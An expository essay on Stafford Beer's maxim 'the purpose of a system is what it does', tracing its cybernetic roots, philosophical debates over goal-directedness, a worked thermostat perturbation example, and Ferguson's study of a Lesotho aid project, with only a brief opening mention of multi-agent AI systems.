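# "The purpose of a system is what it does": the maxim and its use in reading groups of AI agents

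## What does the maxim say, and what did Stafford Beer mean by it?

"The purpose of a system is what it does" is a maxim of Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to companies and governments. Someone who follows the maxim judges a system's purpose by the results it keeps producing and gives little weight to what its designers or managers say. For example, if a company lists health and safety among its values but its workers keep having accidents and falling ill at a high rate, the maxim implies that the accident records are a better guide to the company's purpose than the list of values.

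The engineer Bill Livingston says he heard Beer use the maxim in a speech in Orlando in 1986, found it ungainly, and coined POSIWID as a code word for it. When he visited Beer in Toronto in 1993, he brought a pen engraved with the acronym, and Beer chuckled.

The maxim can now be applied to a new kind of system, the multi-agent AI system. It consists of several AI agents, often language models with tools, whose actions affect one another. Each agent has its own instructions, but the group can produce results that aren't in any agent's instructions. An observer then has to decide whether those results show what the group is for.

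*Laudatio* (Pérez Ríos, 2001), the speech presenting Beer for an honorary doctorate at the University of Valladolid, describes his career. He spent twelve years at United Steel, where he set up the first civilian group for operational research (the use of scientific models in running large organisations). He then ran a consultancy whose clients included six government departments, and from July 1971 until the coup of 11 September 1973 he worked for President Salvador Allende on regulating the Chilean economy. One reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the maxim makes most sense as an answer to clients who defended failing systems by restating what those systems were supposed to achieve.

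### Feedback, boundaries and the observer

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948, from the Greek word for steering, and defined it as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Metaphorum, a group that continues Beer's work, calls the field a meta-science, a search for principles found in every discipline. The pioneers of cybernetics came from fields including neurophysiology, psychiatry, mathematics and anthropology.

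They shared an interest in feedback, in which the result of an action returns as information and changes the next action. *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* gives the standard household example of a thermostat, which switches the heating off when a room gets too hot and on when it gets too cold. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. After an hour, an observer who had never seen the manual could say roughly which temperature the thermostat holds, because it counteracts whatever disturbs that temperature. Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow had used feedback loops of this kind to explain purpose in a 1943 paper, and Beer joined the circle around Wiener's ideas in the years after the war.

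A ministry's edges are less clear than a heating system's, so somebody has to decide where the ministry stops. W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist on whose work Beer built, distinguished the physical thing, which has endlessly many measurable properties, from the system, which is the set of variables an observer picks out. *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* points out that he did not always keep to this distinction, and at times wrote of an animal or a society as a system regardless of who was observing it. The system boundary is the observer's choice of what counts as part of the system and what counts as its surroundings.

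In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a teaching session from 1994, Beer drew the management of an organisation as a square, the process it manages as a circle around the square, and the environment as a wobbly outline around both. He called the outline an amoeba, as a reminder that nobody is very sure where it lies. He warned that even the circle shows only what managers think they are running. Arrows ran both ways between management and process, and between process and environment, forming a pair of feedback loops. Each part could be opened up to reveal smaller systems of the same pattern, as defence contains an army and the army contains artillery. Beer told the audience that there are always people at the bottom, and that "you don't have organisations of computers". A multi-agent AI system is an organisation of computers, which is one reason to be careful about applying his rules to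 it.

For Beer, an arrangement of things becomes a system only when someone perceives a purpose in it. In a passage apparently from 1966, reproduced in the quotation collection *Anthony Stafford Beer*, he wrote that people first notice that some things are related, then detect a pattern in the relations, and then perceive a purpose that the arrangement serves, "and there is a system". So anyone who asks what a system is for already had some purpose in mind when they decided what was part of it.

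*The purpose of cybernetics* (2024) describes a circle in which the observer both watches a system and acts on it. It also describes a later branch of the field that acknowledges the observer's presence, which earlier work had disguised. For example, a director who observes a department, decides what it is really for and sets its budget accordingly changes the department.

### Spare parts and a Welsh railway

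Pérez Ríos, drawing on Beer's published comments about his own books, traced the maxim to *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). In that book, Beer treated a complex organisation as a black box, an object the observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. This approach defines a purposeful system by its output, regardless of wishes or intentions. An investigator studying a steelworks has good reason to start this way, because nobody can trace every interaction inside the works, and interviews with managers show only what the managers believe. The drawback is that two boxes with the same output count as having the same purpose, whatever happens inside them.

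Beer used the sentence in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). In *Viable System Model*, he described that book as a new version, from first principles, of his model of the viable system, a system that can keep itself in existence while its surroundings change. The book starts with the word "system". In *Introduction to Heart of Enterprise*, Beer warned that a definition of the word would be elusive and suggested handling it as a tool, with a tool's limitations. He also promised some mental exercises to loosen rigid attitudes. Two examples in the book, both from his own experience as an irritated customer, resemble such exercises.

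One of Beer's examples concerns his car. The manufacturer supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, which was so slow that the car broke down in other ways and needed other parts before the local garage could finish the original repair. Beer guessed that the company might have seen this as a system for keeping down the capital tied up in spare parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them.

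The other concerns his train journeys from west Wales, where he lived forty miles from a mainline station. To get there, he had to take a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the purpose of the diesel train was to prevent him from working or smoking.

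Beer admitted that the examples might be absurd, but he thought they supported a serious conclusion, that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". The car example best shows his reasoning. The company and the customer can agree that the firm holds few parts and that parts arrive late, yet name different purposes without either making a factual mistake. The purpose therefore cannot be a fact about the supply system that an inspector could find by looking harder. It depends on who is looking and where they draw the system's boundary. The company includes its balance sheet but not the second breakdown, and Beer does the reverse. In the railway example, one observer finds two purposes in one journey by shifting the boundary from the network to the train.

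One could also say of the car example that the company is right and the customer wrong, because the purpose is to save capital and the delay is a side effect. Scott Alexander's main objection to the maxim has this form. Beer cannot answer it with this example, because he only speculated about the company's reasons and had no evidence of how the company behaved when deliveries sped up or capital costs rose. He established only that a sentence like "the purpose of this system is such-and-such" is incomplete until the speaker adds whose point of view it takes and where the system ends.

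### The passage of 1985 and the address of 2001

Beer gave his most exact statement in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), a handbook for applying the model. On page 99, just after a diagram of an ordinary feedback cycle, he set out a sequence:

1. A viable system is in some condition, which Beer called State 1, and it has a purpose.
2. Inputs reach it, and so do disturbances from outside ("perturbations"). They force it to act, and the purpose shapes how it acts.
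3. The actions leave the system itself in a new condition, State 2.
4. "A good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions", and so from the state that results.

Suppose a customer of Beer's car company orders a gearbox from a garage that has run out. The company fetches one from a garage in the next county instead of buying another, so the customer waits a fortnight and the total stock falls by one. An observer can learn almost nothing from a single order like this. But if the company chooses the slow transfer for fifty orders in a row, in both busy and slack months, an observer could fairly say that it is holding its stock down. State 2 of each round is State 1 of the next, which is how a one-off result becomes a persistent outcome, one that the system keeps producing over time and across changing conditions.

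In this sequence the purpose is there from the start and helps to produce the actions. The observer infers it afterwards from its effects. Such inferences can go wrong, which is presumably why Beer asked for a *good* observer. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 1979 text, where the purpose seemed to come entirely from the observer. The two texts are consistent if the observer's choice of boundary determines which system is being discussed, and that system's behaviour then limits what a competent observer can say about it. Beer did not explain this on page 99, but it is hard to see what else he could have meant by "good".

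The aphorism comes next, followed by a reason: there is "no point" in giving a system the purpose of doing "what it consistently fails to do". Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, quotes this line together with the sentences before it and has "consistently", as does a longer transcription of the page that includes the lead-in about states and perturbations. The collection *Anthony Stafford Beer* has "constantly" for the same page. Versions that keep the surrounding sentences are more likely to come from the book itself, so Beer probably wrote "consistently". That word also suits a passage about repeated cycles, since it suggests the same failure time after time rather than failure without a break, though the difference is slight. There is also some confusion about which book the passage comes from. A reader of Quality Digest, which ran a version of Harish's essay, asked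 where the quotations came from and was told *The Heart of Enterprise*.

With either adverb, the reason Beer gives in the sentence after the aphorism is too weak to support it. If a bus company never runs on time, that reason rules out punctuality as its purpose. The aphorism appears to go further and identify the purpose from the other things the company does, but Beer's reason doesn't show which of them it is. Charles Lehman, whose comment Astral Codex Ten reprints, considers the negative half (that a system's purpose is not what it keeps failing to do) the useful insight. Alexander rejects even that half, because an organization can keep failing at something it plainly exists to do.

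Beer returned to the maxim in October 2001, in the address he gave at Valladolid on receiving the doctorate. The journal *Kybernetes* published the address in March 2002 as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). In it, he called the maxim a basic dictum and said that it stands for "bald fact", which he said makes a better starting point than "familiar attributions of good intention", prejudices about what to expect, moral judgement, or plain ignorance of the circumstances. This rules out both a manager's appeal to good intentions and a critic's argument that starts from the wickedness of the management.

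In the same address, however, Beer applied the maxim to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had happened a month earlier, and inferred an objective. An objective has to belong to someone, so this inference goes beyond bald fact. Beer was not a detached observer of world politics and did not pretend to be. In his opening words, he called the attack on New York a crime that the world would long remember, and hoped that the Spanish-speaking world would also remember 11 September 1973, the day Allende died. He told the audience that he had last used his Spanish in those days and still found it difficult to speak.

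The inference does not contradict Beer's rule, which was only about where to begin an inquiry. Someone who starts from the facts may still reach a conclusion about aims, given further evidence. But the inference does limit how neutral one can claim Beer was, because he felt free to go beyond that starting point.

### Three readings of one sentence

Much of the disagreement over the maxim comes from people using the same words to defend different claims. In a 2025 note, the programmer Nelson Elhage distinguished two of these claims, which should have separate names because they require very different evidence.

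On the descriptive reading, the maxim is advice to study what a system does before believing what anyone says about it. Elhage gives the example of a software fault, where the engineer has to ask whether a component really writes an incoming message to the log or is only supposed to. He thinks the advice is close to a truism but worth repeating, because people who know a system's design tend to see the design when they look at the system. The descriptive reading requires only an accurate and reasonably complete record, so an observer who notes a bus's exhaust fumes but forgets its passengers has not followed the advice.

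In his teaching, Beer often set aside the official account of a thing and looked at what people get out of it in practice. In the 1994 session he told his audience that most people think the purpose of market research is to gain knowledge. He thought it did nearly the reverse, cutting the unmanageable mass of facts about the outside world down to a few targets that a firm can aim at. He said the organisation chart had no use except for finding out whom to blame. He did not accuse anyone of a plot in either case.

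People who use the motive reading do look for somebody to accuse. They treat a lasting harmful outcome as evidence that someone wants it, whatever that person claims. Elhage accepts this as a rule of thumb, to be weighed against everything else known about the case, and notes that it belongs more to social and political argument than to engineering. It was also the most popular interpretation among the readers who wrote to Astral Codex Ten. In their version, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it alone, one should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. The inference depends mostly on the condition that people leave the system alone. For it to hold, somebody must have known of the outcome, been able to change it without too great a sacrifice, and declined. The fact that an outcome persists doesn't show any of these things, and Alexander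 complains that in practice people use the maxim to skip the work of finding out.

Beer's method gives little support to the motive reading. Another commenter takes the original sense to be that nobody outside a system can tell whether a given behaviour was intended, so the analyst has to treat the system as a black box. This agrees with what Pérez Ríos reports of the 1959 book. If it is right, the system's output alone can neither reveal a hidden intention nor confirm an advertised one. The customer waiting for a gearbox knows that the parts do not come, but not whether anyone wants him to wait. Only the remarks at Valladolid on the aftermath of the attacks lean towards the motive reading, and one political passage in a ceremonial address is weak support for a general doctrine.

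On the remaining, definitional reading, a system's purpose simply is its behaviour. Some enthusiasts for the acronym say this explicitly, and one has boasted that neither he nor the thousands who had adopted the idea ever met a counterexample. No counterexample is possible under this definition, because a broken thermostat that leaves the room freezing then has the purpose of leaving it freezing, and every other system likewise always succeeds. Since the definition rules out failure, it also leaves no way to say what a repair would restore.

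This reading has more support in Beer than his defenders tend to admit. The aphorism is worded as a definition, Beer called it a dictum, and in 1959, according to Pérez Ríos, he defined a purposeful system by the output of the black box. But in the fuller text of 1985, the purpose helps to cause the actions, and an observer has to work back to it. The systems scientist Donella Meadows, in a passage that one of the blog's readers supplied, likewise wrote that purposes are "deduced from behavior" and that the best way to find them is to watch the system for a while. Both texts treat purpose as something inferred from behavior, and therefore distinct from it.

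The descriptive reading is therefore the one that fits most of what Beer wrote, with the addition that observers choose the variables, the boundary depends on who is observing, and the observer assigns the purpose. Popular versions of the maxim usually drop this addition, though Quality Digest kept it. A system does countless things, and Beer gave no procedure on page 99 for choosing which of them matter. The closest he came was the feedback diagram above the aphorism, in which disturbances arrive from outside and the system acts. An observer using that diagram would watch what happens when something gets in the system's way.

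## When can a purpose be read from behaviour?

The idea of using obstacles to test for purpose is older than cybernetics. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behaviour, retells a comparison made by the psychologist William James in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they just stick to the card. Romeo also moves towards Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he finds a way over or round it. Without the card and the wall, the two cases look much the same to an onlooker, with one body moving towards another.

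### The torpedo and the clock

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define "purpose" in a way that applied equally to machines and animals. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation among scientists at the time. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

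Rosenblueth and colleagues treated every object as a black box, as Beer later treated organisations. They sorted behaviour with a series of divisions that amount to four questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a torpedo | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
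| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": the same torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object head for where the target is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

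People make clocks for a purpose, and the hands move in an orderly way, but the movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun is similar, since people use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore already separated what a thing's makers and users intend it for from whether its own behaviour has a goal.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explains goals by error signals. In negative feedback, information about the gap between an object's current state and its final state changes the object's behaviour to shrink that gap. If a torpedo is pointing ten degrees to the left of a ship, the signal turns it right, and the turn eases off as the gap closes. The torpedo responds to present signals, not to the future collision, so a fully deterministic machine can have a purpose in this sense. A snake's strike at a frog, by contrast, is too fast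 for feedback to correct. The snake has to aim beforehand, and it misses if the frog jumps.

Feedback can also go wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light but turns too far. The light then gives it a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so it turns too far again, and the swings grow until it misses the light. They compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, he makes larger and larger swings as the glass nears his mouth, and spills it. On the 1943 account, his purpose was to drink, because the distance between glass and mouth governs each swing, though someone who judged only by results would have to say it was to spill water. This tradition therefore allowed from the start that a purpose could differ from the result.

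### Taylor's objections

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event. This definition was the weak point of their account, and they conceded that it was vague. They kept it because people know from their own voluntary acts that purposes exist. For example, someone who picks up a glass chooses to drink but doesn't choose which muscles to contract.

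The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the essay defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so that even a still object "behaves" when things around it move. On that definition, a lamppost behaves as cars go past. He also complained that the essay didn't define "correlation", which he took to mean that two things stand in some relation. If that is all it means, a stone that rolls downhill into a hedge has reached a goal. And he doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A spent torpedo ends up in a definite relation to the sea bed as well as to the ship, but we are inclined to call the ship its goal because we know why navies fire torpedoes.

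Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, reports three points from the reply that bear on the maxim. Rosenblueth and Wiener proposed that an investigator could check a supposed goal by placing the system in different situations. They accepted that purposefulness comes in degrees, and were willing to count a magnetic compass and even a weighted roulette wheel as having some. They also denied that a designer's intentions settle the matter, since someone could design a weapon that turns out to pursue the wrong victims through every obstacle.

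The proposal about different situations answers the problem of the sea bed well. If the ship changes course, the torpedo turns with it, but a deeper or shallower sea bed doesn't change the torpedo's course. An observer can find this out without knowing anything about navies. The compass is a harder case for the proposal, because once a compass counts as purposeful, so does much of ordinary physics.

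### The empty mousehole

Taylor's rejoinder, also from 1950, raised the problem of goals that nobody reaches. Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, developed this problem and added a second in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and a 1963 book.

One difficulty is that the goal may be missing or never reached. Scheffler's example is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog plainly seems to be trying to get out, even if the door never opens. Scientists may likewise spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist. The 1943 definition requires a final condition involving "another object or event", but in the scientists' case there is no such object. It is also hard to explain their search by feedback, because an element that doesn't exist sends no signals. A goal that exists but is never reached is less of a problem for the feedback account. The machine that keeps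 overshooting the light never reaches it, but the light is there and the errors are real, so feedback still explains what the machine's goal is.

The other difficulty is that the same behaviour may fit several goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Most people would say it is waiting for a mouse. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes Scheffler's point that the crouching is also consistent with other goals, such as getting cream, since the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared within range. An observer who refuses to ask about the cat's intentions needs something in its behaviour to rule out cream as the goal.

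Scheffler aimed this partly at a criterion that biologists and philosophers had been developing since the 1940s. That criterion is much stronger than the 1943 definition.

### The same result by different routes

The biologist E. S. Russell wrote in 1945 that goal-directed behaviour shows itself in "the use of alternative means towards the same end". Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) turned the thought into a criterion with two conditions:

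- **Flexibility**, which they called plasticity. The system reaches the same result from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Compensation**, which they called persistence. When a disturbance would otherwise prevent the result, the system changes its behaviour and stays on course, at least for disturbances within a certain range.

Their "persistence" requires compensating for disturbances, which the everyday word does not. A boulder may sit on a hillside for a thousand years without compensating for anything. A falcon meets both conditions. It heads for the prey from wherever it starts in a field, and it changes its flight if the prey moves or a tree is in the way.

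Nagel's version is the most exact. Suppose a system, described by the condition of its parts, is in its supposed goal state, G. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, when such a change occurs, other parts change so that by some later time the system is back in G or heading there. The more kinds and sizes of primary variation it can compensate for, the more directively organised it is.

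Nagel's standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, the proportion of water starts to rise, and the kidneys remove water faster. If it sweats, the proportion starts to fall, and the muscles release more water into the blood. The definition doesn't refer to intentions or designers, and an investigator can apply it without knowing how a kidney works.

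Treating flexible, compensating behaviour as a sign of purpose lets in some odd cases. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed and wherever it starts. Its behaviour is flexible and compensating, yet hardly anyone would say that the marble is trying to get there. Nagel replied that in a real goal-directed system, the disturbing and restoring factors must be independent of each other except for the link that the system provides. For example, a steam engine has a governor, a device with spinning arms that lets in less steam when the engine runs fast. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the spread of the arms. Bedau answers that if the bowl is smashed, the marble stops rolling back too, so the bowl was also providing a link.

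Bedau uses a series of increasingly elaborate pendulums to show that other repairs of this kind fail, and concludes that complexity is the wrong thing to look for. On his view, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits no one. The same rolling would have a purpose if the marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance. Tugby's *Teleology* mentions the simpler option of accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, since lifting it out of the bowl is enough to stop it from returning to the bottom.

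For an observer with a practical question, the simpler solution is probably good enough, since few people would confuse a marble with an organisation such as a ministry. But Bedau also points out that a faulty system can correct for disturbances while maintaining the wrong state. A thermostat that has slipped in its housing and holds a room at 14 degrees passes every test for having 14 degrees as its goal, although its owner would call this a malfunction. The criterion therefore identifies what a system is steering towards now, but not what it is supposed to steer towards.

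### A room at 20 degrees

A heating system shows how the criterion works. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside, and the room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Holding 20 degrees then takes 100 × 15 = 1,500 watts. If the gas boiler delivers 6,000 watts when it is on, it has to run for a quarter of the time, or 15 minutes in each hour.

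An observer who watches this room for a week of the same weather will record that the room stays at about 20 degrees and that the boiler burns gas for 15 minutes an hour. Both outcomes are equally steady, and nothing in the record identifies either as the goal. The record would look the same if a timer, rather than a thermostat, switched the boiler on for 15 minutes every hour, since that supplies the 1,500 watts needed to keep the room at 20 degrees.

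Then the observer opens a window, and the heat loss rises to 300 watts per degree. If the boiler has a thermostat, it now runs for 45 minutes an hour, because holding the room at 20 degrees takes 300 × 15 = 4,500 watts. If it has a timer, it still supplies 1,500 watts, which keeps the room only 1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 degrees warmer than outside.

| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 20 degrees, 15 minutes of gas an hour | 20 degrees, 45 minutes of gas an hour |
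| Timer | 20 degrees, 15 minutes of gas an hour | 10 degrees, 15 minutes of gas an hour |

A perturbation test changes the conditions to see whether the system acts to restore an outcome. In the room with the thermostat, gas use triples when the conditions change, but the temperature stays at 20 degrees. Holding that temperature is therefore the goal, and using gas is a side effect, even though the system predictably uses gas every day.

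A careful observer would test both candidates by disturbing the gas use as well. If the observer shuts the window and plugs in a 1,000-watt electric heater, the boiler has to supply only 500 watts, so it runs for 5 minutes an hour. Gas use falls by two thirds, and nothing in the system acts to raise it again. The timer doesn't have gas use as a goal either, even though its gas use looks regular in the table. If someone blocks the burner for ten minutes, the timer doesn't add ten minutes later to make up for it.

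The test works only while the boiler can keep up. On a day of minus 10, with the window open, holding 20 degrees would take 300 × 30 = 9,000 watts, and the boiler has only 6,000. It runs without a break and the room settles at 10 degrees. A visitor who saw this and applied the maxim hastily might conclude that the system's purpose was to burn as much gas as possible. Removing an obstacle can sometimes reveal a goal that a system is failing to reach. With the window shut, 20 degrees takes only 3,000 watts, so the room warms up to 20 and the boiler goes back to running 30 minutes an hour.

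### Watching for a while

Meadows advised watching a system for a while to find its purpose. In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), she gives the example of a frog that turns right and catches a fly, turns left and catches another, and then turns round backwards and catches a third. She concludes that the frog's purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning in any particular direction.

Meadows's inference about the frog is sound, and it matches Nagel's flexibility condition, because the frog gets the same result by three different movements. She didn't have to disturb the frog, because the flies turned up in different places. Her other example is a government that professes an interest in the environment but gives it little money or effort, and she concludes that protecting the environment is not its purpose. Nothing varies in this example, so the observer learns at most that the government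 isn't adjusting its behaviour towards that result, and can't tell which result it is adjusting towards.

Watching a system can be enough to tell its purpose if its surroundings vary in the right ways and the observer records them. Over a winter, an observer could tell the thermostat from the timer. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees by running the boiler for 20 minutes an hour when it is 0 degrees outside and 10 minutes an hour when it is 10 degrees, whereas the timer runs it for the same time regardless of the weather.

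But some heating controllers measure the temperature outside and never measure the room. One might supply 100 watts for every degree the outside air is below 20. As long as the window stays shut, its record is the same as the thermostat's in any weather, so an observer couldn't tell them apart however long they watched. Opening the window would reveal the difference within an afternoon, because this controller would keep supplying 1,500 watts while the room dropped to 10 degrees. It resembles the snake in the 1943 paper because it gets no feedback on whether its action has succeeded.

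An observer who disturbs a system becomes part of what happens. This hardly matters with a boiler, but office staff who notice that someone is testing them may behave differently, and the observer then learns only how they behave during tests. A disturbance the observer didn't cause, such as a strike or a sudden budget cut, avoids this problem but usually changes several things at once.

### Goals out of reach and goals that coincide

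The usual reply to Scheffler's example of the dog also involves imagining an obstacle removed. The dog never leaves the cave, but its pawing has a goal because it would leave if the door opened. Nagel sometimes wrote this way himself, describing what the kidneys would have done if there had been more water in the blood.

Tugby collects counterexamples, such as a cat that wants a mouse but takes the salmon its owner offers just as the mouse appears. In *Teleology*, the dog gets its open door, feels the bitter cold on its nose and decides to stay. In both cases the animal had the goal but did not behave as predicted. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" makes the definition circular, because interference then has to mean whatever keeps the animal from the goal. Some philosophers say instead that the system must contain a representation of its goal, as a thermostat has a dial that points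 to 20. This may determine what the goal is even when the system never reaches it. Critics doubt that a thermostat represents anything, and an investigator who looks for the dial is no longer judging by behaviour alone.

These examples are a bigger problem for a definition of goals than for a test for them. A symptom can tell a doctor a lot even if some patients with the disease don't have it. If the dog runs out on nine mild days and stays in on one freezing day, an observer has good evidence that it wanted to get out. The problem of goals that are never reached is therefore manageable if someone can make them reachable for a while, but it remains in full if nobody can. For example, no change of conditions will let a chemist find an element that can't exist, so an observer has to read the chemist's notebooks or ask what the chemist is looking for.

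Each test can narrow the goals that fit the behaviour, but never to just one. To tell whether the cat is crouching for the mouse or the cream, an observer could seal the mousehole and see whether the cat leaves, then take away the cream and see whether it stays. The tests look for what the crouching depends on, since the cat could be tempted by cream without crouching for it. They can rule out the cream, but they can't show whether the cat is after mice in particular or any small animal that lives in a hole.

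Even the thermostat has this problem. Opening the window showed that it holds something at 20 degrees, but not whether that was the room or its own sensor, because both cooled together. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat that warms its sensor by 3 degrees, the room falls to 17 while the sensor stays at 20, which shows that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor. A perturbation test can distinguish between two possible goals only if the observer has thought of both and found a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

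Under Beer's maxim, an observer starts from what a system does. The tradition from Rosenblueth to Nagel adds a reason to look further, since a system produces many results and acts to protect only some of them. A persistent outcome is a candidate for a goal, but the observer also has to know what happened when something threatened that outcome, and whether the system or somebody outside the chosen boundary corrected it. If a householder resets the heating timer whenever the room feels cold, then the heating system and the householder together are holding the room at 20 degrees, not the heating system alone.

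## What has this way of thinking shown about organisations?

An observer can seldom disturb a ministry or a prison on purpose, as one can a heating system. People who study organisations therefore work mostly from records, interviews and whatever disturbances happened to come along. Veryard, in *Approach*, the introduction to a blog about the maxim, adds to Beer's advice that they should look for the loops that maintain the status quo. Spelled out, this becomes a procedure:

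1. Fix the system boundary and keep to it.
2. List the system's persistent outcomes, including the ones nobody complains about.
3. Compare the list with the stated purpose.
4. Ask what keeps each outcome in place, and who could change it.

An observer with good records can list the outcomes and compare them with the stated purpose, but needs evidence about the people involved to find out what keeps those outcomes in place. Veryard also suggests inferring a hidden system and its purpose from an unexplained pattern. This is much riskier, because an imaginative person can invent a system to fit any pattern.

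### A livestock project in Lesotho

James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of a foreign aid project, comes close to this procedure, although Ferguson, an anthropologist, did not get it from Beer. In 2013 he told Gilman and Ticktin, in *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, that people in the field kept asking why development projects fail and how to do better next time. Lesotho was full of failed projects, so he asked what they were in fact doing.

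Lesotho is a small, mountainous country entirely inside South Africa. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), a 1975 World Bank report described it as a peasant society that modern development had hardly touched. The Thaba-Tseka project was based on this description. Canada's aid agency, CIDA, funded it with the World Bank, the British government and the government of Lesotho. According to Ludewig's *Reading Notes*, about 90 per cent of the land was fit only for grazing, so the planners concentrated on livestock and pasture. By about 1980 the project had grown to include services, roads and local government, according to *The Ironies of Development*, Freund's 1990 review of Ferguson's book. For a few years it also promised "popular participation".

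By 1979 the project had not come close to any of its production targets, and CIDA's own evaluation that year found that villagers thought their lives had got worse. One difficulty was that the planners had no legal power to limit herds or keep animals off the pasture. In Ferguson's account, which Cochrane reproduces in *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, a chief let them fence 1,500 hectares for an association of graziers. CIDA's evaluators called the association an outstanding achievement, but by the end of the following year people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office.

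The planners had also misread the local economy. More than 60 per cent of the area's young men worked in South African mines, and farming produced only about 6 per cent of Lesotho's national product. Families kept cattle to pay bridewealth and to have something to live on once the men were too old or badly injured to mine, so they rarely sold any, even when money was short. The economists inferred that the animals were too poor in quality to sell or that the owners couldn't reach a market, but the villagers knew where the market was, how to get there and what a cow would fetch.

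What the project achieved was quite different from what it had planned. It built a road to the capital, Maseru, and a centre that became the seat of a new district. A post office, a police station, an immigration office and a prison followed, along with officials who regulated the chiefs. In 1983 the army began stationing many troops there. One development worker predicted that the villagers would go on farming as before and waiting for wages from the mines, except that the taxman would now live down the valley.

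Ferguson concluded that the aid industry in Lesotho was a machine for extending bureaucratic state power, with poverty as its point of entry. By this he meant more offices, staff and procedures, not greater control over people, and in the 2013 interview he stressed that the state could control very little. He also found that talking about poverty as a technical problem let the government carry out contentious political work under cover of a mission that nobody could object to. This is the "anti-politics machine" of the title, which Ferguson compared to the anti-gravity machines of science fiction.

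Ferguson denied that any of this was a conspiracy: "it really does just happen to be the way things work out." He was responding to radical critics. Freund explains that many of them saw the development industry as a plot to further the interests of capital, and that Ferguson thought they had missed how rarely the projects did capital any good. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't rule out a plot, because a plot can fail.

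The denial fits the foreign planners much better than it fits the government of Lesotho. The ruling Basotho National Party had lost the 1970 election and refused to leave office, and the mountains were an opposition stronghold. Ferguson wrote that the government wanted political control there. The project hired hundreds of labourers through Village Development Committees, which were party organs, and people often alleged that party supporters got the jobs. When Ferguson asked the project's coordinator about the committees in 1983, he seemed never to have heard of the connection, and said the project couldn't afford to get involved in politics. The villagers knew more about the project's politics than he seemed to. The government had taken good fields for the project's trees and ponies without compensation, and somebody uprooted the saplings and drove the ponies over a cliff.

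One episode comes close to a perturbation test. The project's decentralisation plan would have moved some authority away from Maseru. Freund reports that the government stopped that part while using the project's resources to establish its new district administration more firmly. So when one component threatened central control, the government acted against it and kept the components that helped. This is better evidence of an aim than the police station and the prison, because a government with no interest in controlling the mountains might still have built both. But it is a single episode, and it is not evidence of what CIDA wanted.

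Ferguson went further and suggested that donors and governments may go on supporting failed projects *because* the projects have such uses. Freund called the hypothesis about state expansion fertile but "somewhat unproven", and the case of Thaba-Tseka is evidence against it. CIDA left by March 1984, just after the troops had arrived and the new administration had become established. Its officials told Ferguson that they had ended the project on its merits and not for lack of money. If the growth of the state had been sustaining Canada's funding, the funding should not have stopped then.

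The hypothesis fits the evidence better if the system includes more than this one project. Thaba-Tseka was one of more than 200 development projects in Lesotho, and their failures did not stop new ones from starting. But Ferguson's own description of the agencies suggests a simpler explanation, that their staff are skilled at arguing that the next project will turn out differently. Someone would have to compare projects that failed equally badly at farming, and see whether those that had built roads and offices attracted more support afterwards, to choose between the explanations.

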